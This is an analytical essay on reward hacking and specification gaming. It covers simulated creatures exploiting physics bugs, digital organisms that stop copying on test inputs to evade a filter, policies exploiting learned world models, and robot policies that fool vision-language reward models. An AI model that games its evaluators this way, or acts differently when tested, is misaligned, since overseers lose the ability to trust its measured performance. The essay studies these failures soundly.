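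Krakovna and colleagues also argue that exploits of simulator bugs are relevant to the real world, even though it has no such bugs. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to a failure of abstraction, in which the designers made a false assumption about how the simulated world works. The designers of a real traffic system could make the same mistake if they assumed, without ever thinking about it, that the routing software had no security holes. Krakovna and colleagues add that such assumptions become more likely as tasks get too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

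The analogy holds for the designers' assumption but not for the impossibility of the event. If an agent broke into traffic software, real lights would change and real cars would move, so nobody would doubt that the event had happened. With the sliding robot, the difficulty is deciding whether the event happened at all. The robot is therefore evidence that a search can find behavior that exploits an unstated assumption, but it provides very little evidence about what a physical robot would do.

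Lehman and colleagues answer a related objection, that evolution in a computer is "only a simulation". They argue that such systems can be seen as real instances of evolution, because programs really are copied with changes and compete. This is a good argument that the selection is real, but it doesn't show that the swimming is, because the speed in the water depended on an arithmetic error.

The actual outcome is the one the designers wanted, which depends on what they built the simulator for. The physicists wanted an arrangement of carbon that could exist, and they didn't get one. Sims wanted creatures that moved realistically, so the twitching swimmers failed too. In Q*bert, the actual outcome depends on whether the team wants to compare search algorithms or have an agent that plays well.

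### Box surfing

Sometimes the designers don't settle what the actual outcome is. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, hiders get a reward of 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. Seekers get the opposite. During the first 40 percent of a game, the seekers can't move and nobody gets a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

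After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the yard and locking them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last new strategy. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp to get onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter.

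A person who stands on a box can't drag it across a room by pulling on it, because every pull on the box comes with an equal pull on the person. In the game, an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the designers allowed this even when the agent wasn't touching the ground. Grabbing a box ties it to the agent, so an agent that grabs the box it is standing on and then moves takes the box along.

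OpenAI wrote, in an announcement reproduced by the technology news site The Sociable, that the agents used tools to "break our simulated physics". The surfing didn't break the simulated physics, because the engine applied exactly the force that the environment's designers had specified, and so a shorter time step wouldn't make it disappear. The surfing is still physically impossible, because no body can push itself along without pushing against something.

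No reading was false either, since the seekers did come to see the hiders, which is what the reward measured. Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of the six stages of strategy that emerged from the competition, which are their main result. At the end of the paper, they list the same behavior among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the surfing shows that competition leads to new strategies but doesn't demonstrate skills that would be useful in the physical world.

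The same game had other kinds of exploits. According to Packt Hub, a site for programmers that summarized OpenAI's findings, hiders used faulty contact physics to remove ramps from the yard, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a correctly angled ramp. In rare cases, hiders took a box and kept running. A person could do that too, so this last case is a wrong goal rather than a physics error. The published version of the game subtracts 10 points from agents that go too far outside the yard.

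### Learning compared with selection

Box surfing and the twitching arose differently, and the difference affects what we can say about each agent. A Sims creature lived for ten simulated seconds, and a separate program then gave it a single score for its whole life. The creature never received that score, and nothing in it changed as a result. When people say the creatures "learned" to exploit the bug, they are describing a change in the population, since no single creature ever twitched faster because twitching had been rewarded.

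In hide-and-seek, the same neural network kept playing while training changed it. Training assigned credit to individual moments of a game, so it could reinforce the act of grabbing a box while standing on it. Training also used a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic received the full game state, including objects the agent couldn't see.

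Hide-and-seek training included an explicit estimate of future reward, and Sims's evolution didn't. But the critic, the network that made this estimate, was separate from the policy and worked only during training. During play, the policy received the positions and velocities of what it could see, distance sensor readings, each agent's team, and the time left for preparation, but not the reward. These inputs did show a seeker whether a hider was in view, which is nearly the same as what the reward measures. A seeker could therefore have aimed at bringing a hider into view, or it could have had only a habit of riding boxes toward shelters. A Sims creature, whose perceptions came from its own limbs, had much less information about its success.

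### Organisms that stopped for the test

Selection alone can produce even a false reading that looks like deliberate deception. Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves. Nobody calculates a fitness score for them, and those that copy themselves faster become more numerous. If an organism also performs small calculation tasks on its inputs, the system rewards it by running its code faster.

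Ofria wanted to study how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to keep their copying speed from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then started to rise again.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. The test deleted mutants that copied quickly everywhere, but a mutant that copied quickly in the population and stopped on the test inputs appeared not to copy at all, so it survived and outnumbered its slower relatives. Over many generations, organisms that stopped on the test inputs filled the population.

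Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms evolved to "recognize" the inputs and were in effect "playing dead" in front of a predator. This recognition requires only an instruction that makes copying depend on the input. The organisms received numbers, but no test result or sign that they were being tested. The false reading resulted from Ofria's filter, which removed every fast mutant except those it measured wrongly.

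He first tried to fix this by giving the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time. A mutant that performed such a task half of the time had an even chance of looking no faster than its parent in the test. If it passed, it could still perform the task in the population and copy itself faster there.

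Ofria's second repair worked. His first had made the separate test more like the population, and the second removed the need for that test. He tracked copying speeds along family lines in the population itself and removed, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

### What followed the repairs

The other cases in Lehman and colleagues' collection also had repairs, and the results were mixed.

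| Case | Repair | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | Sims patched the errors in the motion and collision code | Many other ways of moving, without violations of physics |
| Cheney's vibrating robots | More damping at the ground, a larger minimum body and a new rule for the time step | More realistic movement |
| NERO's wall climbers | The developers closed the loophole left by the engine bug | Robots that walked around the walls |
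| Punch's carbon atoms | The physicists changed the model to rule out atoms on one point | Low energies that broke a different physical law, after which the physicists ended the collaboration |
| Sims's falling creatures | Creatures had time to settle before movement counted | Creatures that moved themselves along |
| Krcah's towers | The score used the lowest block instead of the center of gravity | Somersaulting poles with nearly tenfold scores |

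In NERO, the score must have been a reasonable stand-in for what the developers wanted, since the robots behaved as intended once the engine's error was fixed. The carbon model had more than one fault, and after the first was fixed, the search exploited the next. Krcah's new score fixed one problem but introduced another. In each case, breeding followed whatever the score then favored, which is good evidence that it had been selecting for the score all along. A collection of amusing surprises probably overrepresents failed repairs.

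These results don't show what the exploiting creatures would have done once the exploits were fixed. Lehman and colleagues write that the NERO robots "acquiesced" to walking around walls, but no individual robot changed its behavior. The game bred new robots under new rules. To learn how the old robots would have behaved, the developers would have had to put them unchanged into the repaired game. A twitching swimmer in a corrected simulator would most likely keep twitching and get nowhere, because nothing in it responds to its score.

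People also repair only the errors they notice. Krcah found the somersaults by watching his creatures, and Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly. Watching catches a robot that walks up a wall, but it would miss an engine error that made an ordinary-looking gait 5 percent faster. Finding that error would require a comparison with the physical machine, or with the original environment when the simulator is a learned copy of one.

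## Measuring the gap: policies trained inside a learned simulator

A simulator can be a hand-written physics engine or a neural network trained to imitate an existing environment. The network learns from recorded interactions with that environment to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. Researchers call such a network a world model. A policy can then train entirely on the network's predictions, choosing an action, receiving the predicted observation, and choosing again. This saves time on a physical robot and avoids damaging it.

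Training a policy inside a learned simulator also makes the gap between measurement and outcome easy to calculate. The original environment still exists, so researchers can run the finished policy in both and subtract one score from the other. Nobody could do this with Sims's swimmers, because their water existed only in the simulator.

### Monsters that didn't fire

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) uses a task from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved when the average score is above 750.

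One network learned to compress each picture from 10,000 recorded games of random play into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player dies, from the current numbers, the player's action and its own memory of the game so far. The policy was a single layer with 1,088 parameters that received the compressed picture and the second network's memory. Evolutionary search adjusted these parameters so that the policy would survive as long as possible in the game the second network predicted.

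In early experiments, the search found a policy whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some games. When a fireball began to form, the policy could move in a way that made it vanish. Monsters in Doom don't behave this way. The network had learned only from random play, so its predictions could be badly wrong in situations that random play rarely reaches. Because the search selected for survival time, it favored movements that led to those situations.

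The second network gives probabilities for several possible next situations, and the program draws one. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and ran each in Doom for 100 games.

| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in Doom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
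| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

The policies trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better than random play, which scores about 210 in Doom. The best score on the public leaderboard was 820.

Low temperatures make fireballs rare in the simulator. Suppose the network gives a fireball a 10 percent chance of appearing in the next step. The usual way to apply a temperature τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1.15 the fireball's chance rises to about 13 percent, but at τ = 0.1 it falls to about one in 3.5 billion. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at 0.1 the monsters didn't fire whatever the policy did. A policy that stood still would probably have scored about 2,100 too, so the largest gap in the table has little to do with the trick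 of making fireballs vanish.

Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back and made tricks harder to find. A trick that depends on the network's exact response to a series of movements fails when that response varies from game to game, but avoiding fireballs usually works.

The policy trained at a temperature of 1.30 had the smallest gap, with nearly equal scores in the model and in Doom. But the policy trained at 1.15 did better in Doom, which is what the researchers cared about. At 1.15 the model was harder than Doom, and the policy scored higher in the game than in the model. Its Doom score of 1,092 may be a little inflated, since it is the best of five noisy scores.

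### The gap that selection creates by itself

The same effect is much larger when a search picks the best of thousands of policies. Suppose 1,000 policies have true values T that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model measures each as M = T + E, where the error E is independent of T and has mean 0 and standard deviation s. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so

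best measured score ≈ 3.24 · √(1 + s²)

Only a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in the measured scores comes from true value. The expected true value of a policy with measured score M is therefore

E[T | M] = M / (1 + s²)

With s = 1, the best measured score is about 4.6 and its expected true value is about 2.3. With s = 3, the measured score rises to about 10.2 and the expected true value falls to about 1.0. The table also includes smaller and larger searches.

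| Policies compared | Error s | Best measured score | Its expected true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 13.8 |

The errors average zero over all the policies, so the model is not biased. The whole gap comes from selecting the top-scoring policy, and it grows with the number of policies compared. Each policy in this calculation is a pair of random numbers, so it cannot detect or exploit anything.

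The winner is still better than average here, because the errors are independent of true value and follow a bell curve. A real simulator could have a fault that gives an enormous score to a few bad policies, and then the winner might be no better than a policy picked at random. Running the winner again in the same model wouldn't expose the fault, because the model would make the same error again. Exposing it requires testing the winner in the real environment or, at least, in a model trained separately on other data.

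### Overestimates and reversed rankings

A model can also overestimate every policy by the same amount and still rank them correctly. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted and actual returns of plans from several methods that plan inside a learned model. All the methods overestimated the return by about 2, probably because the researchers had deliberately fitted a value estimate toward the better outcomes. There was no clear sign that combining a gradient-based optimizer with random sampling exploited the model's errors more, though this might be expected.

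*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if some policy A scores higher than some policy B in the model but lower in the environment. The paper proves that if the set of policies includes every small variation of at least one of them, a model can avoid this only by ranking all the policies exactly as the environment does or by giving them all the same value. This remains true when the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't show that training will find a pair of policies that the model misranks.

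The same paper limits how large a reversal can be. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state, for any state and action. Let H be the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Solving the paper's formula for the size of the reversal gives

ε = δ · H(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1))

If one policy outscores another by more than ε in the model, it can't score lower by more than ε in the environment. If δ is 0.01 and H is 10, ε is about 0.8 out of a maximum of 10. If H is 100, ε is about 50 out of 100. A model that misplaces only 1 percent of the probability at each step can therefore be badly wrong about long tasks.

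### Robots trained on predicted video

Robot researchers now train policies inside networks that predict video. The policies are often vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a policy trained on one demonstration per task and trained it further inside a video model. A small classifier supplied the reward by judging whether each predicted image showed a completed task. They then checked the policy outside the video model on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks that had also supplied the video model's training data.

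The policy's success rate inside the video model kept rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. Jiang and colleagues give these results only as curves, so the gap is hard to quantify. The policy still improved in LIBERO, where its success rate on two groups of tasks rose from 50.0 to 75.8 percent with a video model trained only on the original policy's behavior. A policy can learn to exploit a model's errors and still become much better, as in the calculation above.

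Video models also tend to err in the policy's favor, probably because they learn mostly from successful demonstrations. In one recording in *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, a robot fails to lift a milk carton. Given the same actions, the video model produced a clean lift. No policy had been trained to cause this error, whereas OpenAI's robot hand had to move to a particular place to look as if it was grasping.

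In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered sequences in LIBERO to see which failed. On one group of tasks, a released world model predicted success for 79 percent of 484 failing sequences. Its predictions were no better than chance at separating failures from successes. Four versions of the model, trained further on verified failures, predicted success for between 30 and 43 percent of the failing sequences.

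In the version that Xu and colleagues describe in most detail, the repair also made the model wrongly predict failure for more of the successful sequences, 38 percent instead of 31. On another group of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5 percent of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99 percent of successes. These experiments show an error that a policy could exploit, but they don't include a policy that learned to exploit it.

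### Short rollouts, fresh data and penalties

Each prediction feeds into the next, so errors accumulate over a long simulated episode, or rollout. A common response is to start from a real observation and predict only a short way ahead, as the robot-hand system *DexWAC* (2026) does. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns in 30 test episodes of one task, swinging up a jointed pendulum. It attributed this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. When Jiang and colleagues started some rollouts near the moment where the task usually goes wrong, the policy's success rate rose from 79.7 to 82.5 percent.

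Fresh data had a larger effect. As a policy changes, it reaches situations that the model's training data didn't cover. Jiang and colleagues compared two video models trained on 2,500 recordings each. The first used only recordings of the original policy, and the second replaced 1,000 of them with recordings of the partly trained policy. Policies trained with the first model succeeded 77.5 percent of the time, and those trained with the second succeeded 82.5 percent of the time. The gap between success rates inside and outside the video model also narrowed after the update.

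Another response is to lower the reward where the model's predictions are doubtful. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained walking policies for a four-legged robot in a model with five prediction heads. They took the disagreement among the five, u, as a sign of uncertainty, and changed the reward r to

r̃ = r − λ · u

With λ at 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed outside it, where the robot collided with things or couldn't walk. With λ at 2.0 or more, the policies were too cautious and stayed in familiar situations. A value in between worked best. Only λ differed between policies, so this is good evidence that the unpenalized policies had been exploiting doubtful predictions, although the scores again appear only as curves.

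Here too, a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better policy. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated this setup and found that the gap shrank as λ grew, partly because the reward in the model fell. The penalty also works only where the five heads' predictions differ. If all five learned from the same successful demonstrations, they could all predict a success that wouldn't happen.

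In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to score a predicted clip's unreliability, H, from 0 to 1, and multiplied the reward by (1 − αH). Average success in LIBERO rose from 48.7 percent before training in the model to 63.7 percent, while the best rival, a version of WoVR without the data update, reached 60.9 percent. The best α differed between groups of tasks, and Chen and colleagues chose it from results on the same tasks, so some of the 2.8-point lead may come from selection. On a physical robot, the new policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, the original in 27 and the rival in 29, but 40 trials are too few to separate the new policy from the rival.

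### Whether the policy can tell the model from the world

A large gap between the score in the model and the actual outcome is not enough to conclude that training selected for the model's score. We also need to know that training widened the gap, because at the lowest temperature the Doom monsters would not have fired at an untrained policy either. The curves from Jiang and colleagues do show the gap widening, but some of that could come from the policy drifting into unfamiliar situations, where the video model tends to predict success anyway. Li and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence, because removing the penalty raised the score in the model and lowered performance outside it.

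None of this shows that a policy distinguishes the model from the world. Ha and Schmidhuber describe an agent that can "fool" the model and manipulate its hidden states, but the evolutionary search found the exploit, as with Sims's creatures. Each policy calculated its movements as weighted sums of its inputs, which had the same format in the model and in Doom.

Training also did not reward the ability to tell the model from Doom. Every game that counted took place inside the model, so behaving differently in Doom would not have changed a policy's score. A policy that could tell the two apart and had also learned to dodge could have stopped fireballs in the model and dodged them in Doom, which would have narrowed the gap. Ofria's digital organisms, in contrast, evolved to behave differently in the test environment and in the population, because their survival depended on what they did in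 both.

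## Testing whether the reward caused the exploit: robots trained on visual scores

Li and colleagues got good evidence of an exploit by changing only the penalty on doubtful predictions. A similar comparison can test whether a reward caused an exploit. Researchers train two copies of one policy from the same starting point, with the same algorithm and amount of practice, but base one copy's reward on the measurement and the other's on the actual outcome.

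The owners of the heating robot could reward one robot based on the wall thermostat's reading and an identical robot based on a thermometer out of reach. For example, both robots might lean on the thermostat in 5 percent of hours before training. After training, the thermostat-trained robot might lean on it in 25 percent of hours and the thermometer-trained robot in 8 percent. The effect of the thermostat reward would then be (25 − 5) − (8 − 5) = 17 percentage points. Both robots may lean on the thermostat more after training because they move around the house more, and subtracting the thermometer-trained robot's increase removes that effect.

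The 2017 robot hand experiment lacks this control. OpenAI did not report training a hand with a reward for actually holding the object, so we can't tell how often the hand would have hovered anyway. The control is practical in a robot simulator, because a program can read the position of every object directly while a reward model judges only the camera images.

### Programs that score robot videos

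When a robot learns by reinforcement, each attempt has to be judged, and researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to do this. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to watch a whole attempt and score its progress on a written instruction from 1 to 5. Most recorded robot videos show successes, so the team created examples of failure by cutting successful videos short and by pairing videos with instructions that the robot had not carried out, including near misses.

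In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For a successful recording of T frames, the target progress at frame t is t/T, so it rises steadily to 1. The model also predicts whether the task is complete and which of two recordings better fulfils an instruction. To make its scores depend on the instruction, the team trained it on pairs of recordings from different tasks and set the target progress to zero for the recording that didn't match the instruction.

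Lee and colleagues ran a version of the control. In three simulated tasks, policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's success signal. Policies also did better when their reward model was more accurate on recordings it hadn't seen (correlation 0.83). But the team compared only success rates, which don't show how the policies failed.

The failures can affect how well a robot learns. Liang and colleagues trained a physical arm with each reward model in turn. Success rose from 20 percent to 85 percent with Robometer but only to 55 percent with RoboReward, over 20 test trials each. RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

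### Perceived success and true success

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested reward models under harsher conditions. Their robots began with random movements and learned only from a model's scores, without demonstrations or any signal of true success. The 40 tasks, such as closing a drawer or pulling a lever, came from four simulators and a physical robot arm. Their own model, SOLE-R1, writes out its reasoning about each moment of a video and gives a progress score between −100 and 100.

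For each task, the researchers plotted the finished policy's perceived success against its true success. Perceived success is the highest progress the reward model predicted in an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is the highest real reward from the simulator in an attempt, averaged the same way. A policy with high perceived and low true success has exploited its reward model. If both are low, the scores gave the policy too little to learn from.

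Policies trained on SOLE-R1's scores succeeded at least half of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 for Google's Gemini models. The researchers also reviewed 100 recordings by hand and sorted the failures by the reward model's main error. Policies trained on GPT-5 or Gemini scores mostly failed by fooling the reward model, while those trained on SOLE-R1 mostly failed for lack of guidance.

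| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Took closeness or alignment for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Missed a brief event, such as first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

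GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a nearby gripper for a grasp, as people had with OpenAI's hand. Schroeder and colleagues write that policies learned to place "the camera or objects" to cause such errors. With GPT-5 and Gemini, the policies probably placed the objects and the arm, because the team gave those models only the view from an external camera, not the one on the robot's wrist.

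The team then changed the reward model's training data. SOLE-R1 had learned partly from failures, made by inserting random movements into successful simulated demonstrations. The team trained another version on expert recordings only, although some of these included stretches played backwards. Policies exploited this version more often, by hovering near the target object or lining the gripper up with it. SOLE-R1 had evidently learned from the random failures to distinguish a gripper near a handle from a drawer that has moved. When the team instead removed the written reasoning, the scores became flatter and noisier, and more policies failed for lack of guidance.

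The ablation is the best causal evidence in the study, since only the reward model changed while the robots, tasks and learning algorithm stayed the same. But its results appear only as a plot, and the plot of perceived success covers only finished policies. GPT-5 might also have overrated the random movements at the start, so training may not have created all of the gap. The researchers also never trained a policy on the true outcome, so we can't tell which tasks were too hard for the algorithm. The study is a preprint with three training runs per simulated task and one per physical task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from 2025, and newer models may be harder to exploit.

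### One drawer, two rewards

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing control in *CRITICHACK*. In their main task, a simulated arm faces a cabinet whose upper drawer starts partly open, and it must open the middle drawer at least 54 millimeters. If it fails but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimeters further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The researchers read these outcomes from the simulator state, which the reward models never receive.

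The starting policy was a diffusion policy that had learned from demonstrations, without any learned reward. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a short series of movements. One group of copies trained on Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, and another on true completion, meaning how far the middle drawer was actually open. Each copy made 5,040 practice attempts, and the researchers then tested it from the same 512 starting conditions. RoboReward's larger model supplied a third reward.

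| Reward | Training runs | Success (17.2% at the start) | Wrong-object failures (14.1% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Training on Robometer therefore led to about 9 points more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome. Policies from both groups ended about equally far from the starting policy, so the Robometer-trained policies didn't fail more just because they had changed more.

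The result is unlikely to be chance, because the smallest increase among the five Robometer runs (9.2 points) was larger than the largest among the five completion runs (4.1). If the reward made no difference, every split of the ten runs into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only 2 of the 252 possible splits put the five largest increases in one group, a probability of about 0.008. The separation held after three more runs with each reward.

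The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14 percent of attempts, so training with Robometer selected for an existing behavior and made it more frequent. This doesn't settle whether the finished policy also aims at the score.

A team without access to the simulator state would probably have missed the problem. Success rose, and Robometer appeared to be accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. For Robometer, it was 0.85 on the starting policy's attempts. Of the 424 failures, however, only 72 were wrong-object failures. Against those, the probability was 0.54, hardly better than a coin toss, and against the other 352 it was 0.91. The overall figure is the weighted average:

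(72/424) · 0.54 + (352/424) · 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The other failures hid the mistake because they were so numerous and easy to recognize. This qualifies the finding by Lee and colleagues that accuracy on recordings predicts how well a policy will do. That accuracy may predict success rates without revealing a failure that the reward model scores the same as a success.

### Why both outcomes grew

Robometer scored successes higher on average than wrong-object failures, 0.64 against 0.61, but training on its scores still made wrong-object failures more common. A formula for how training changes the frequency of each behavior explains this.

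Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces the execution τ, a whole attempt from start to finish, and let r(τ) be its score. Suppose training finds the policy π that maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started. If we raise π(τ) slightly, the objective changes at the rate

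r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) − β

At the maximum, this rate has to be the same for every execution, because otherwise moving probability from one execution to another would improve the objective. So log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) equals r(τ)/β plus a constant, which means that

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Adding up all the executions that end in outcome c gives the outcome's new share:

p(c) ∝ p₀(c) · E[exp(r/β) | c]

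Here p₀(c) is the starting share of outcome c, and E is the average over the starting policy's executions with that outcome. Training multiplies each share by a factor that depends on the outcome's scores, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

In the drawer task, successes, wrong-object failures and other failures started at about 17, 14 and 69 percent. Their mean scores were 0.64, 0.61 and 0.18, the last inferred from the overall mean of 0.32. For simplicity, we treat the score as constant within each outcome. With β = 0.5, the factors are exp(1.28) = 3.60, exp(1.22) = 3.39 and exp(0.36) = 1.43. Multiplying each starting share by its factor gives 0.61, 0.47 and 0.99, and dividing by their sum, 2.07, gives new shares of about 29, 23 and 48 percent. Successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while other failures shrink.

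| β | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

With weak training, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean score is above the overall mean. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 against an overall mean of 0.32, so they became more common even though they never outscored successes. They start becoming less common only when few other failures remain and their scores are compared mainly with those of successes.

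The last row assumes constant scores, but real scores vary. Luo and colleagues also worked with a second starting policy that had previously trained on both reward models. Of the 16 executions with the highest Robometer scores in that experiment, 13 were wrong-object failures. Strong training on scores like these moves the policy from successes to wrong-object failures, as happened in a restricted version of the drawer task where training could only choose among 24 fixed sets of random numbers for the policy to refine. In one run, training on Robometer's reward reduced successes from 12 to 4 out of 64 and increased wrong-object failures from 8 to 54. When the same run used true completion as the reward, the policy ended with 54 successes and 1 wrong-object failure.

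Results from the second starting policy also support the explanation that low-scoring failures turn into both successes and wrong-object failures. The researchers ran each policy from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

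The formula only approximates full training. When Luo and colleagues applied it to the actual scores of the first policy's executions and chose β to match the observed rise in reward, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over all eight Robometer runs, the increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviors occur, but training also produces new behavior.

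### Predictions made before training

The formula needs only runs of the starting policy, so it can predict an exploit in advance. Luo and colleagues tested this on a task where the arm has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy was either blue or nearly the same red as the target cube.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. In one scene, about three quarters of its stacks used the cube in what the researchers call the first position, whichever cube that was. A decoy stack therefore replaced a stack with the right cube, and the rule had to compare the scores of those two stacks. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. With the blue decoy, the scores depended more on the cube than on its position.

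| Placement | Mean score of decoy stacks | Mean score of correct stacks | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Grow | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | Not grow | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red and blue decoys | about 0.45 | 0.67 | Not grow | 18% → 0% |

The researchers fixed all three predictions before training, and all three held. Policies trained on true success ended with no decoy stacks in any placement. In the placement where decoy stacks increased, the effect of training on Robometer instead of true success was 68.8 points. In the other two, policies trained on Robometer stacked the correct cube in 88 and 84 percent of attempts, so a team testing only those placements would have concluded that the reward model worked well.

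The placement with both decoys is the most demanding test. The policy makes one choice of position for both decoys, and Robometer's scores, averaged over the two, favored the right cube's position. The right cube's share of all stacks rose by about 50 percentage points with each decoy. If the policy could respond to each decoy separately, the formula would predict a weaker preference for the right cube with the near-red decoy.

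The rule predicts correctly only if we know what an outcome competes with. In the placement with the target second, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and the average attempt scored 0.34. The comparison used for the drawer would have predicted that decoy stacks would become more common, but they disappeared. Luo and colleagues worked out the right comparison by studying how the starting policy chose cubes, which takes more work than comparing two averages.

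### Trials on a physical arm

The researchers then ran the drawer policies, without further training, on a physical robot arm in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They ran 40 trials for each of the three Robometer policies and three completion policies, and 120 for the starting policy. They mixed the conditions in random order and chose the main comparison before the first trial.

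The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2 percent and the completion policies in 10.0 percent. The 14.2-point difference between the two rewards has a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 points. Success rose under both rewards, from 10.8 percent to 17.5 with Robometer and 20.0 with completion. These trials show that the behavior carries over from the simulator to a physical cabinet, but they don't test what a robot would learn from scores given to real camera images, because all the training took place in simulation. Robometer had the same scoring error on the real videos, where it gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures 0.59 on average and its successes only 0.34.

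We can't estimate how common such exploits are from this study, a preprint with two simulated tasks and between one and eight training runs per reward. Both tasks require a reward model to tell similar objects apart, which earlier research had found to be a weakness of vision-language models. In the restricted version of the experiments, which also included a reward model called LIV, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 settings.

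### An accurate picture, misread

OpenAI's evaluators mistook hovering for grasping because a flat picture doesn't record depth. But anyone can see in the drawer images that the upper drawer is open and the middle one is not, so the images were accurate and the evaluator, Robometer, misread them.

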